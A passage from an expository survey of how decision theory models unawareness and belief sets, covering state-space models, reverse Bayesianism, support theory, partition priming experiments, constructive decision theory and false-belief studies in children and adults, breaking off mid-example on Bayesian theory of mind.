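In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) reply that the theorem requires its conditions to hold in too many states. An observer includes some states only to describe what an agent considers possible. For example, to model rational players who doubt one another's rationality, the observer needs states in which players are irrational, but doesn't predict that any player will be irrational. Fritz and Lederman call the states that represent the situations of interest "real", and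 require the conditions on unawareness to hold only in those states.

They give an example with four states, of which we can take only state 1 to be real.

| True state | States the agent considers possible | Groups of states she can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

In state 1, she is unaware of the event {1, 2}, because it separates state 2 from states 3 and 4. She could draw this distinction only in state 2, so her unawareness of {1, 2} is the event {1, 3, 4}. In state 1, she is unaware of {1, 3, 4} too, as AU-introspection requires. She also doesn't know that she is unaware of {1, 2}, because she considers state 2 possible, and in state 2 she is aware of it.

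In states 3 and 4, she would know that she is unaware of {1, 2}, which violates KU-introspection. These states aren't real, but they block the proof because "she doesn't know that she is unaware" is no longer true in every state, so necessitation no longer implies that she knows it. The model also allows her to know in state 1 that she is unaware of something without knowing what, since in every state there is some distinction she can't draw.

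Fritz and Lederman then prove an impossibility result of their own, whose assumptions need to hold in only one state. Suppose that anyone who is aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone who is aware of "p and q" is aware of both. In a state space, an event $E$ is the same set as "$E$ and $S$", where $S$ is the set of all states, so someone who is aware of $E$ is aware of $S$. Since $S$ is the negation of the empty event, they are also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same set as "the empty event and $F$" for any event $F$, so anyone who is aware of one event is aware of every event.

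Whether this rules out ordinary state spaces depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. In the Holmes story, Inspector Gregory hadn't been attending to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night, but he understands at once when Holmes mentions it. Someone without the concept of a black hole can't conceive of one. Gregory might be unable to process an extremely complicated sentence about the dog, even though he has every concept in it.

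Processing concerns sentences, and someone who can process "p and q" can probably process p, so ordinary state spaces may fail for processing. Fritz and Lederman reject the corresponding assumption for attending and conceiving, which concern events. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" are both true in no state, so they express the same event. Someone can therefore conceive of this event by thinking only about sheep. This defence works only if all contradictions have the same content, which is the view that led to logical omniscience. People who take the contents of belief to be sets of worlds already accept this view, but others have little reason to.

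### States that leave questions open

*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday 2024) uses partial states, which leave some questions open. In its version of the Watson story, the dog barks in one state and doesn't in another, and a third, partial state leaves open whether it barks. If the dog doesn't bark, Watson is aware only of the partial state, so he can't draw the distinction between barking and not barking.

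Watson can then never know that he is unaware of barking. "Watson doesn't know that he is unaware of barking" is therefore true in every state, so it is the same event as "it is raining or it isn't". Watson knows this trivial event, so plausibility fails. Holliday thinks it should fail here, because Watson can know the trivial event without having thought of it in terms of barking. Similarly, a student can be aware of a number without being aware of every other number from which someone could calculate it.

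Holliday therefore weakens plausibility. An agent that is unaware of $E$ still never knows $E$. It also doesn't know that it doesn't know $E$, unless "the agent doesn't know $E$" is true in every state. With this exception, an agent can satisfy the theorem's other conditions and still be unaware of something.

Holliday also rejects a common definition, due to the economists Modica and Rustichini, on which an agent is unaware of something if it doesn't know it and doesn't know that it doesn't know it. An investor might be convinced he knows that a company is profitable when it is hiding its losses. He doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. By this definition, he is unaware of the company's profitability, even though he has a firm opinion about it. He may instead be unaware of the kind of fraud the company is using.

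Holliday proves that, in his model, awareness cannot be defined in terms of knowledge and belief. Two agents may know and believe nothing beyond the trivial event, even though only one of them can consider whether the dog barked. A complete list of the events an agent knows and believes is therefore not enough to determine what it is aware of.

### Models with several state spaces

Another approach gives agents different state spaces. In the survey *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) illustrates it with the owner of a firm and a potential buyer. Shares are worth $100 each. A lawsuit would reduce their value by $20, and an innovation would increase it by $20. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and the buyer only of the innovation. Modeling this example requires four state spaces.

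| What the space can describe | States |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | both; lawsuit only; innovation only; neither |
| Lawsuit | lawsuit; no lawsuit |
| Innovation | innovation; no innovation |
| Neither question | a single state |

Projections map each state to a less expressive space by dropping whatever that space can't describe. For example, "lawsuit only" becomes "no innovation" in the innovation space. Whichever of the four states in the full space is true, the buyer's set of possible states is {innovation, no innovation}, in the innovation space. A buyer who had considered the lawsuit and ruled it out would instead have the set {innovation only, neither}, in the full space. Both buyers think a share is worth $100 or $120, but the observer can record the difference in what they considered.

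The theorem doesn't apply to this model because of how the model treats negation. "There will be no lawsuit" is true only in states that can describe lawsuits, so in the innovation space neither that sentence nor its negation is true. The model also lets people reason about what others have missed. The buyer knows that the owner hasn't thought of the innovation, and the owner knows that the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit. At $100 a share, neither expects to lose by trading.

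Schipper compares this with Fagin and Halpern's earlier method, which attaches to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent knows a sentence if it is on the list and true in every state the agent can't rule out. These lists are flexible enough to represent even someone who reads only the top few results of an online search and misses a better one further down. But the states describe the situation as the analyst sees it, and if the buyer saw the model, she would learn about the lawsuit from it. With either method, the observer must already have thought of the lawsuit to record that the buyer hasn't.

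### When a new state comes to mind

Once the second trader has heard of negative prices, he needs a probability for them. Ordinary updating can't supply one, because it only removes states and rescales the rest. An agent that has ruled a state out may be better prepared. Brafman and Tennenholtz's robot has a rank for the cupboard even while ignoring it, but it can't have one for a place it has never conceived of.

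The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule that they call reverse Bayesianism. When a new state comes to mind, the old states keep their relative probabilities:

$$\frac{p'(s)}{p'(t)} = \frac{p(s)}{p(t)} \quad \text{for all old states } s \text{ and } t,$$

where $p$ gives the probabilities before the discovery and $p'$ those after it. If two states had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the new one gets 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.48 and 0.32. If the agent later rules out the new state, ordinary updating restores 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule is ordinary updating in reverse. It doesn't determine the 0.2, however. A cautious trader could give the new state 0.5 and a confident one 0.01, and both would follow the rule.

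*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) extends the idea to changes in how finely an agent divides the world. Someone planning a nuclear power plant on an island may not foresee a tsunami, or may foresee one without considering which direction it could come from. Dietrich gives six axioms under which an agent maximises expected utility before and after such changes and revises its beliefs by fixed rules. Events the agent was aware of both before and after the change keep their relative probabilities. Some probabilities, which represent objective risks, never change. The agent may also rescale the utilities of familiar outcomes, whereas in Karni and Vierø's theory only the probabilities change. If awareness never changes, Dietrich's theorem reduces to Savage's.

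The rule gives no guidance for some discoveries. Suppose the planner has two states, "storm" and "calm", and after hearing about tsunamis uses "dangerous seas" and "calm" instead. Only "calm" appears in both lists, so there is no ratio to preserve.

The rule can also seem wrong when a new possibility changes how strongly the old evidence supports each state. Suppose a detective gives the butler a probability of 0.6 and the gardener 0.4, partly because the butler's fingerprints are on the safe. She then realises that the gardener could have planted them, which she had never considered. This weakens the case against the butler, so the ratio of 3 to 2 should change. A defender can reply that the old state was really "the gardener did it without planting fingerprints". If planting gets 0.2, the butler has 0.48 and the gardener without planting has 0.32. The ratio between these two is still 3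 to 2, although the gardener's total of 0.52 now makes him the likelier culprit. But this reply redescribes the old state using a distinction that the detective had never drawn, and an observer who wants to predict her new beliefs needs to know beforehand which description to use.

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues tested the rule in the laboratory in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025). When the changed situation kept elements of the old one, participants did not systematically deviate from reverse Bayesianism. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their old view of the situation with a different one. An earlier version, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2020), covers two preregistered experiments and adds that participants didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they had no good reason to foresee one. These results support the rule for modest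 surprises, though a lack of systematic deviation is weaker evidence than a close fit. They also concern events that people failed to foresee but may have been able to conceive of.

### Causes that people overlook

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, published by the same researchers in 1978, on what happens when a list leaves out possibilities that people know about. Students saw a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. They estimated how many of every 100 such failures were due to each cause. One group saw six named causes and a category for all other problems. Two other groups saw only three of the named causes, and their instructions warned that the list was probably incomplete. The table gives the average answers in per cent.

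| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29 people) | Second shortened tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

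The first group gave a total of 46.8 per cent to "all other problems" and the three causes missing from the first shortened tree. People who saw that tree would have put the same total under "all other problems" if they had allowed for the missing causes, but they put only 14 per cent there. With the second shortened tree, the figure should have been 61.1 per cent, but it was 22.7. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

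Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience but did little better. Sixteen of them saw the first shortened tree and put 21.5 per cent under "all other problems". Judging by the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, it should have been 44.1 per cent.

These mechanics certainly had the concept of an ignition fault, and they hadn't ruled one out. In Fritz and Lederman's terms, they were probably not attending to it. Some participants may instead have taken the short list as a hint that other causes were rare, in which case they had thought of those causes and judged them unlikely. In either case, adding a category for everything else didn't make up for the missing causes. This is a problem for Dominitz and Manski's proposal to include a leftover state for "none of the above", because a decision maker may give that state far too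 little weight.

### What choices can separate

If a buyer is indifferent between two contracts that differ only in who pays for a lawsuit, we can't tell from her indifference whether she has ruled out the lawsuit or never thought of it. Bets for and against the lawsuit can reveal more. Suppose she values bets at their average payout and would give the lawsuit a probability of one half if she were undecided.

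| Buyer | Value of $10 if there is a lawsuit | Value of $10 if there is no lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | $5 | $5 |
| Has ruled out a lawsuit | $0 | $10 |
| Has never thought of a lawsuit | no effect on her choices | no effect on her choices |

Dietrich attributes this test to Schipper, who counts an agent as unaware of an event if both the event and its negation are null. An event is null if the outcomes that acts have in it make no difference to the agent's choices. Zero probability can't explain why both are null, because an event and its negation together cover the whole state space, and an expected-utility maximiser for whom both were null would be indifferent between all acts. If both are null for the buyer and the buyer still prefers one act to another, the observer needs a model that allows for unawareness.

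It is hard to test this by offering her a bet on a lawsuit, because the offer has to mention lawsuits. The observer could put the terms in the small print and see whether they affect her choice, but if they don't, she may not have read them. The observer could also mention lawsuits openly and see whether her choices change. If she had already ruled lawsuits out, her choices should stay the same, unless she takes the remark as a hint. If her choices do change, she may have lacked the idea of a lawsuit or just not been attending to it.

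Slovic and colleagues report that sales of earthquake insurance increase sharply after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade. The fall suggests that attention plays a part, because the evidence from the earthquake doesn't disappear when people stop thinking about it. The increase alone could be a reasonable response to new evidence.

Dietrich allows observers to use other evidence, including how the options were presented, what the agent reports about its own concepts, and how its brain responds. Asking the agent is the most direct method, but the question can change the answer. Dekel and colleagues describe a doctor, fifty years before their paper, who had never conceived of a disease like AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have learned that she didn't know.

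## Whether the set depends on how the decision is described

The wording of a question can change people's answers even when it mentions nothing new to them. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) gave people a short account of a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". These are the same event, but the second group's median estimate was higher.

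This is hard to explain if people have one fixed set of possible worlds, since both questions are about the same worlds. Perhaps people assemble a set when they read a question, and some who read the shorter description left out hung juries. Or perhaps everyone had hung juries in mind but gave them more weight when the question named them.

### Support theory

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of two descriptions $A$ and $B$ is true, the person gives $A$ the probability

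$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)},$$

where $s$ is support. A description may cover several possibilities without naming them. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of "homicide", which covers homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger. According to the theory, "homicide" has at most as much support as "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", which in turn has at most as much as its two parts have when people judge them separately.

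Suppose someone is judging how a stranger died. She gives "natural causes" a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" a support of 4. The table shows what happens when the question splits natural causes into two parts with supports of 5 and 3, and she adds their probabilities.

| Description | Support | Probability of natural causes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural; unnatural | 6; 4 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Heart disease; other natural causes; unnatural | 5; 3; 4 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

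The probability of unnatural causes falls from 0.40 to 0.33, even though the description of those causes hasn't changed. If she values bets at their average payout, she will pay $63 for a bet that wins $100 if the death was natural, but only when she sees the longer description.

Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 115 students and staff at Stanford. They described university students who each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course each student had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major separately. The four probabilities should add up to one, but for all except 7 participants they added up to more than one.

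Suppose, for example, that the four majors have equal support, but people give "some other major" only half the combined support of the three majors it covers. Each major then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4, and the four probabilities add up to 1.6. Koehler and colleagues predicted that people would neglect the alternatives more when the evidence for the major in question was strong. As predicted, the totals were higher for statistics and Western civilisation, which another group had rated as closely related to all four majors, than for French literature and modern physics.

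The theory doesn't fit every result. It implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below one in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that naming unusual or unlikely parts of a category could lower the category's judged probability instead of raising it.

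### Choosing between lists

Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, extended support theory from judgments to choices. They consider contracts, such as insurance policies, that list events and the outcome for each. One policy has a $500 deductible for surgery. Another lists separate $500 deductibles for a laminotomy (an operation on the spine) and for other surgery. Both policies provide the same cover, but a customer may pay more for the second because it reminds her of an operation she hadn't considered.

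In Ahn and Ergin's model, each event $E$ has a weight $\nu(E)$. A description divides the state space into a partition $\pi$, and the agent gives each cell of the partition the probability

$$\mu_\pi(E) = \frac{\nu(E)}{\sum_{F \in \pi} \nu(F)}.$$

She then picks the act with the highest expected utility, so she behaves as Savage's theory requires as long as the description stays the same. An observer can detect the effect of the description only by changing it. Changing it makes no difference if the weight of every event is the sum of the weights of its parts.

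At the other extreme, every event has the same weight, and the agent divides her probability equally among whatever the description lists. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert did this with two tosses of a coin. He listed three cases: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. He treated these as equally likely, so he put the probability of at least one head at 2/3 instead of the correct 3/4. If he had split the first case by the result of the second toss, he would have had four cases and reached the right answer.

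The model does assume that the relative weights of two cells stay the same however the description divides everything else. For example, if heart disease has a weight of 5 and unnatural causes a weight of 4, the ratio of their probabilities must still be 5 to 4 when the description splits "other natural causes" into cancer and the rest. An observer can test this assumption by comparing bets under different descriptions.

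Ahn and Ergin warn against taking the partition in a contract for the agent's own view of the world. To find out what she already had in mind, they look for events that can be added to any description without changing her choices, and they call these events foreseen. If she gives every event some weight once a description names it, then the negations and combinations of foreseen events are also foreseen, and the weights of foreseen events add up in the ordinary way.

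An event is completely unforeseen if it adds nothing to the weight of a larger event until a description names it, but has some weight once it is named. The table applies these definitions to the stranger's death. Heart disease always has a weight of 5 and unnatural causes always have a weight of 4.

| How the agent treats "other natural causes" | Weight of "natural" before the split | Probability of "natural" before | After |
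|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen, with weight 3 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Partly considered, with weight 3 once named | 6 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Completely unforeseen, with weight 3 once named | 5 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| No weight even when named | 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

An agent can therefore make some distinctions however the decision is described, and add others when a description supplies them. In the last row, she may have ruled out other natural causes beforehand, or she may have overlooked them until she read about them and then rejected them immediately. Ahn and Ergin accept that her choices cannot show which of these happened.

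### How wording affects judgments and prices

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) worded the same question in two ways that suggest different divisions of the possibilities. Some participants judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or won't be. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Someone who knows nothing about the weather might answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second.

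In three questions of this kind, 49 per cent of the answers to the many-way wording were exactly one divided by the number of possibilities, compared with 19 per cent for the two-way wording. To check whether the many-way wording simply lowered people's estimates, the researchers also asked about an event that covered more than half of the listed possibilities. For that event, the many-way wording raised the average estimate from 0.61 to 0.72.

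The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. Participants who had read part of a recommendation letter judged the probability that a job candidate would succeed. The median answer was 0.40 with the two-way wording and 0.23 with the many-way wording. In a study of choices, where some participants received real rewards, 23 per cent of 74 people took the riskier option with the two-way wording, compared with 11 per cent of 70 with the many-way wording.

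In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of these studies online with 603 Americans. They found weaker effects in the same direction for two of the three original questions, for the event covering more than half of the possibilities, and for the job candidate. They found no consistent effect for the remaining question or for the choice between options. The original choice study had 144 participants, and Ding and Feldman calculated that reliably detecting an effect of that size would require 508. So the evidence that wording changes people's judgments is much stronger than the evidence from this design that it changes their choices.

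How much people know about the subject also matters. Ahn and Ergin report that Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, asked business students at Duke University about the salaries of recent graduates. The students' answers depended heavily on how finely the question divided the salary ranges when it was about Harvard law graduates, but much less when it was about graduates of their own programme. American students' estimates for the Jakarta stock exchange were also very sensitive to the number of intervals. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

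Such errors can occur even in markets, where traders who recognise them can make money. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price gives a rough estimate of the event's probability. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) found that prices in these markets were biased towards $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of events the market lists.

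Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes evidence from laboratory experiments, markets with well-informed traders at large financial institutions, and nine years of horse races. Bettors thought long shots had a better chance when fewer horses were running, as a bias towards $1/N$ predicts. But a long shot may actually have a better chance against fewer horses, so the laboratory experiments are clearer evidence than the races.

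### Building the states out of the description

In these experiments, the researchers decide which descriptions refer to the same event. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume and colleagues try not to decide this for the agent. They start with the agent's preferences between programs of the form "if $t$ then $a$ else $b$", where $t$ is a test (a statement that is either true or false) and $a$ and $b$ are things the agent can do. Programs can contain other programs, as in "if the scan is clear, have surgery; else if the tumour is small, have radiation; else do nothing".

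The agent also has a theory, a set of statements she takes to be true in every state. With $n$ tests there are $2^n$ combinations of true and false, and her theory rules out some of them. For example, if she thinks a clear scan means there is no tumour, she rules out the combination "the scan is clear and the tumour is small". The remaining combinations can serve as her states if she can compare every pair of programs. A program then specifies an action for each state.

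The central axiom, called cancellation, limits which preferences she may have. Consider these two pairs of programs:

- Always have surgery; always have radiation.
- Surgery if the scan is clear, otherwise radiation; radiation if the scan is clear, otherwise surgery.

One pair of plans is "always have surgery" and "always have radiation", and the other is "surgery if clear, otherwise radiation" and "radiation if clear, otherwise surgery". Whatever the scan shows, one plan in each pair leads to surgery and the other to radiation. Suppose she likes "always have surgery" at least as much as "surgery if clear, otherwise radiation". These differ only if the scan is not clear, so she must think surgery is at least as good as radiation in that case. Cancellation therefore requires her to like "radiation if clear, otherwise surgery" at least as much as "always have radiation", because these also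 differ only if the scan is not clear. The full axiom extends this requirement to longer lists of plans.

Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy cancellation, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities under which she prefers the programs with higher expected utility. If she cannot compare some programs, each state may also need to specify one way of completing her preferences, and she may need several probability distributions instead of one. So the observer has to supply only the tests and the basic actions, not a list of states.

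The result is not unique. Suppose she ranks the four programs in this order: always surgery, surgery only if the scan is clear, radiation only if the scan is clear, always radiation. Any probability above 1/2 for a clear scan fits this ranking.

One of their examples is a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some saw how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others saw how many would have died.

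| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

The two sets of figures contain the same information, but 18 per cent chose radiation when shown the survival figures and 44 per cent when shown the mortality figures. Blume and colleagues treat "the survival figures are correct" and "the mortality figures are correct" as separate tests, though to the modeller they denote the same event. An agent whose theory doesn't include "90 live if and only if 10 die", and the equivalents for the other figures, may have states in which only one of the two statements is true. The utilities below are invented, and the three states are equally likely.

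| State | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of figures are correct | 6 | 5 |
| Only the survival figures are correct | 8 | 5 |
| Only the mortality figures are correct | 2 | 5 |

If she assumes the survival figures are correct, surgery is worth 7 on average and radiation 5. If she assumes the mortality figures are correct, surgery is worth 4 and radiation still 5. So she chooses surgery in the first case and radiation in the second, and maximises expected utility in both. If she realises the figures are equivalent, only the top row remains, and she chooses surgery either way.

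This explanation gives the agent more states than the modeller has, including some that are arithmetically impossible. The impossible states resemble the peculiar state that Grabiszewski added to Ellsberg's urn, although here they come from statements the agent has read. But the theory does not predict that the mortality figures will make radiation more popular, and an observer could reproduce the opposite result by swapping two of the utilities.

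Their treatment of support theory has a more specific problem. Suppose one home insurance policy covers "damage" and another covers "storm damage, fire damage and other damage". Blume and colleagues suggest that the customer realises that each listed kind is damage, but not that the list covers all damage. The event "damage" would then contain every listed kind, so it could not be less likely than the list. Yet support theory predicts that the customer will give the single word the lower probability. To reproduce that prediction, a model with a fixed set of states and ordinary logic would need states in which a storm damages her house but there is no "damage".

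It seems more natural to suppose that the longer policy gives her new tests to think about, and so a new set of states. Blume and colleagues point out that different descriptions of a problem use different languages, but they leave changes of language during a decision to later work. They also allow interpretations in which the agent fails to recognize that two tests are logically equivalent. This avoids assuming that the agent is logically omniscient, but gives the observer even more states to choose from.

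### Doing without separate states and acts

In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory with no separate lists of states, outcomes and acts. An agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, such as "it will rain", "I will take the umbrella" and "I will get wet". An act is a proposition that she can make true.

This removes an odd requirement of Savage's theory, that an agent rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Savage's cook, for example, has to rank an act that produces a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and ruins all the eggs if it is good. Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they think cannot happen. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the observer can leave such propositions out.

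The theory also makes an act's value independent of how finely the observer divides the possibilities. If $X_1, \dots, X_n$ is any partition into propositions that are possible given $A$, the desirability of $A$ is

$$D(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid A)\, D(A \wedge X_i).$$

Suppose a woman who leaves her umbrella at home thinks that the chance of a dry day is 0.6, of drizzle 0.3 and of a downpour 0.1, and that these would be worth 8, 4 and 0 to her. Leaving it is then worth $4.8 + 1.2 + 0 = 6$. If the observer merges drizzle and downpour into "rain", rain has a probability of 0.4 and an average desirability of 3. Leaving the umbrella is still worth $4.8 + 1.2 = 6$.

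Bolker's version has no complete possible worlds, because any proposition that the agent considers possible can be divided further. An observer therefore never has to decide when a description of a state is detailed enough, but still has to decide which propositions to include. If negative oil prices are missing from a trader's propositions, the trader may have ruled them out or never thought of them. The theory leaves out impossible propositions by design, so it cannot record the difference.

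The Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't explain the experiments on wording either. If "natural causes" and "heart disease or other natural causes" are the same proposition, they have the same probability and desirability, so changing the words should have no effect. An observer can treat them as two propositions that might differ in truth, but this is what Blume and colleagues do with their tests. The theory removes the need for a list of complete states but leaves open which propositions the agent distinguishes. If that depends on the wording, the original problem remains.

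### Missing worlds or biased weights

The experiments on unfamiliar subjects give some support to the view that people build a set for each question. So do the fault trees, where people overlooked causes that the diagram left out. People often seem to divide the possibilities into cases that seem interchangeable, cross out those that the information excludes, and count the rest, a procedure that Fox and Levav describe in *Partition–Edit–Count*. A Monty Hall contestant does this when she crosses out door 3 and gives each of the other two doors a probability of 1/2. Small changes in how Fox and Levav worded the problems and grouped events affected people's answers.

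But people can divide the same worlds into different cases without leaving any out. "Sunday will not be the hottest day" covers the same six possibilities as a list of the other six days. Ahn and Ergin find it implausible that anyone answering the question had failed to foresee Monday. Everyone in the Stanford experiment knew there were four majors, and a bettor can see how many horses are running. In these cases the belief set seems to stay the same while the probabilities change.

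*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* offers a model of this kind, in which a judgment combines the underlying support for an event with a tendency to treat all the events as equally likely. Suppose someone's evidence gives Sunday a probability of 1/7, and she averages this with the probability Sunday would have if all the listed cases were equally likely. She will answer about 0.32 (halfway between 1/7 and 1/2) when two cases are listed and 1/7 when seven are listed, even though she considers the same days both times.

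The same tendency appears when there are no possible worlds to leave out. Blume and colleagues describe a survey by Benartzi and Thaler in which employees divided their retirement savings between two funds. Many put half in each, whether the choice was between stocks and bonds or between stocks and a fund that was half stocks. So a preference for equal shares may affect probabilities the same way it affects money.

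Sloman and colleagues' results also favour biased weights. Naming unusual causes of death made the whole category seem less likely, but it should have seemed more likely if the names only reminded people of worlds they had forgotten. Another explanation is that people take the wording as a hint about what is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to estimate the percentage of couples who had as many children as the last digit of their own phone number. The digit could not be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

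The evidence mostly favours a fixed set with biased weights when the possibilities are familiar, but the description may add worlds to the set when they are unfamiliar, such as an operation that a customer has never heard of. An observer may also need to know how the agent groups the worlds, depending on the agent's decision rule. Suppose a bet costs $3 and pays $10 if Sunday is the hottest day of the week. An agent that gives equal weight to each case it lists will value the payout at $5 if it lists "Sunday" and "another day", and at $1.43 if it lists all seven days, so it will take the bet only with the shorter list. An agent that goes by the worst case will refuse the bet with either list.

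Group averages can hide the difference between missing worlds and biased weights. In the example of the stranger's death, an average answer of 0.60 could mean that everyone partly considered other natural causes, or that 60 per cent of people overlooked them completely and answered 0.56 while the other 40 per cent considered them fully and answered 0.67. Researchers would need to show the same person both descriptions to separate these explanations.

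Ahn and Ergin's account of memory suggests showing the longer description first, because researchers can't make someone forget a possibility once the description has reminded her of it. If she had overlooked other natural causes, she should still answer 0.67 when she later sees only "natural" and "unnatural". If naming the parts had only made them more prominent, her answer should fall again once the names are removed.

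## What happens to attributed beliefs when the observer assumes the wrong set

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children aged 3 to 9 a story about a boy called Maxi, who leaves chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it somewhere else. The children had to say where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came back. The right answer is the cupboard, because he didn't see his mother move it. Hundreds of later studies have found that children under four usually get such questions wrong and older children usually get them right.

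The younger children have no trouble when Maxi's belief is true, so they can follow the story. In the false-belief version, Maxi's belief set contains only the state with the chocolate in the cupboard, although his information leaves open that someone has moved it. The children mistakenly give him their own belief set, which contains only the state with the chocolate in its new place, so they expect him to look there.

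How much a correct answer proves depends on how many places the story mentions. *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that children don't reliably succeed with more than two places until they are 6 or 7. With two places, a child could reason that Maxi missed the move and will therefore get it wrong, which leaves only one place. With three, the same reasoning leaves two places, so the child has to work out which one Maxi has in mind.

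### Giving the agent one's own information

Adults make a milder version of the same mistake. In *Naïve epistemics*, Bio and Khemlani cite work by the psychologists Birch and Bloom on the "curse of knowledge," in which people who know how an event turned out find it harder to judge what others believe about it. For example, someone who knows that a firm later collapsed may think its investors must have expected trouble. One explanation is that people start from their own point of view and adjust it too little.

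Bio and Khemlani tested whether adults also attribute their own conclusions to other people. In a typical problem, Taylor is in the study during a scavenger hunt, and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear". There is a globe in the library. Participants are asked what follows.

Taylor's knowledge leaves three possibilities: a globe and "pear", no globe and "pear", and no globe and some other password. The participant also knows that there is a globe, which leaves only the first possibility, so the participant can conclude that the password is "pear" but Taylor can't. Many participants still answered that Taylor knows the password is "pear", which Bio and Khemlani call an omniscience error. They suggest that people imagine a possibility and tag it with the name of the person who has it in mind. When people then learn another fact,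 they find it easier to add it to the possibility tagged "Taylor" than to keep a separate possibility for the facts.

In the first five experiments in the table, participants built their answers by clicking on words and phrases. In the last, they typed them.

| Version of the problems | Participants | Omniscience errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 44% |
| Answers use different verbs from the problem | 43 | 50% |
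| The last fact begins "You discover that" | 43 | 39% |
| The problem adds that the agent doesn't know the last fact | 45 | 27% |
| As above, and half the questions ask what the agent can conclude | 55 | 17% |
| Original, with typed answers | 55 | 13% |

The first three figures probably overstate how often people make this error. In half of those trials, the agent was in the same room as the object and could easily have seen it, but Bio and Khemlani still counted "knows" as an error. In the original version, the error rate was 54 per cent on these trials and 33 per cent when the agent was elsewhere. The buttons also included "knows" and "believes", which may have prompted people to use those words. Even so, when participants were told outright that the agent didn't know the last fact, more than half of them made the error at least once.

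People can also confuse the belief sets of two other agents. In another experiment, 36 participants read statements such as "Amari believes that Riley believes that the animal is a buzzard". When asked whether it follows that Amari believes the animal is a buzzard, 69 per cent said yes. It does not follow, because Amari may think Riley has mistaken a hawk for a buzzard.

### Working backwards from actions

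Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states "theory of mind". Bayesian theory of mind describes it as calculating which beliefs and desires, from a list of those an agent might have, best explain what the agent did. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to his campus, which has two parking spaces for them. From his office door he sees the Korean truck in the near space. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far space, and goes back to the Korean truck.

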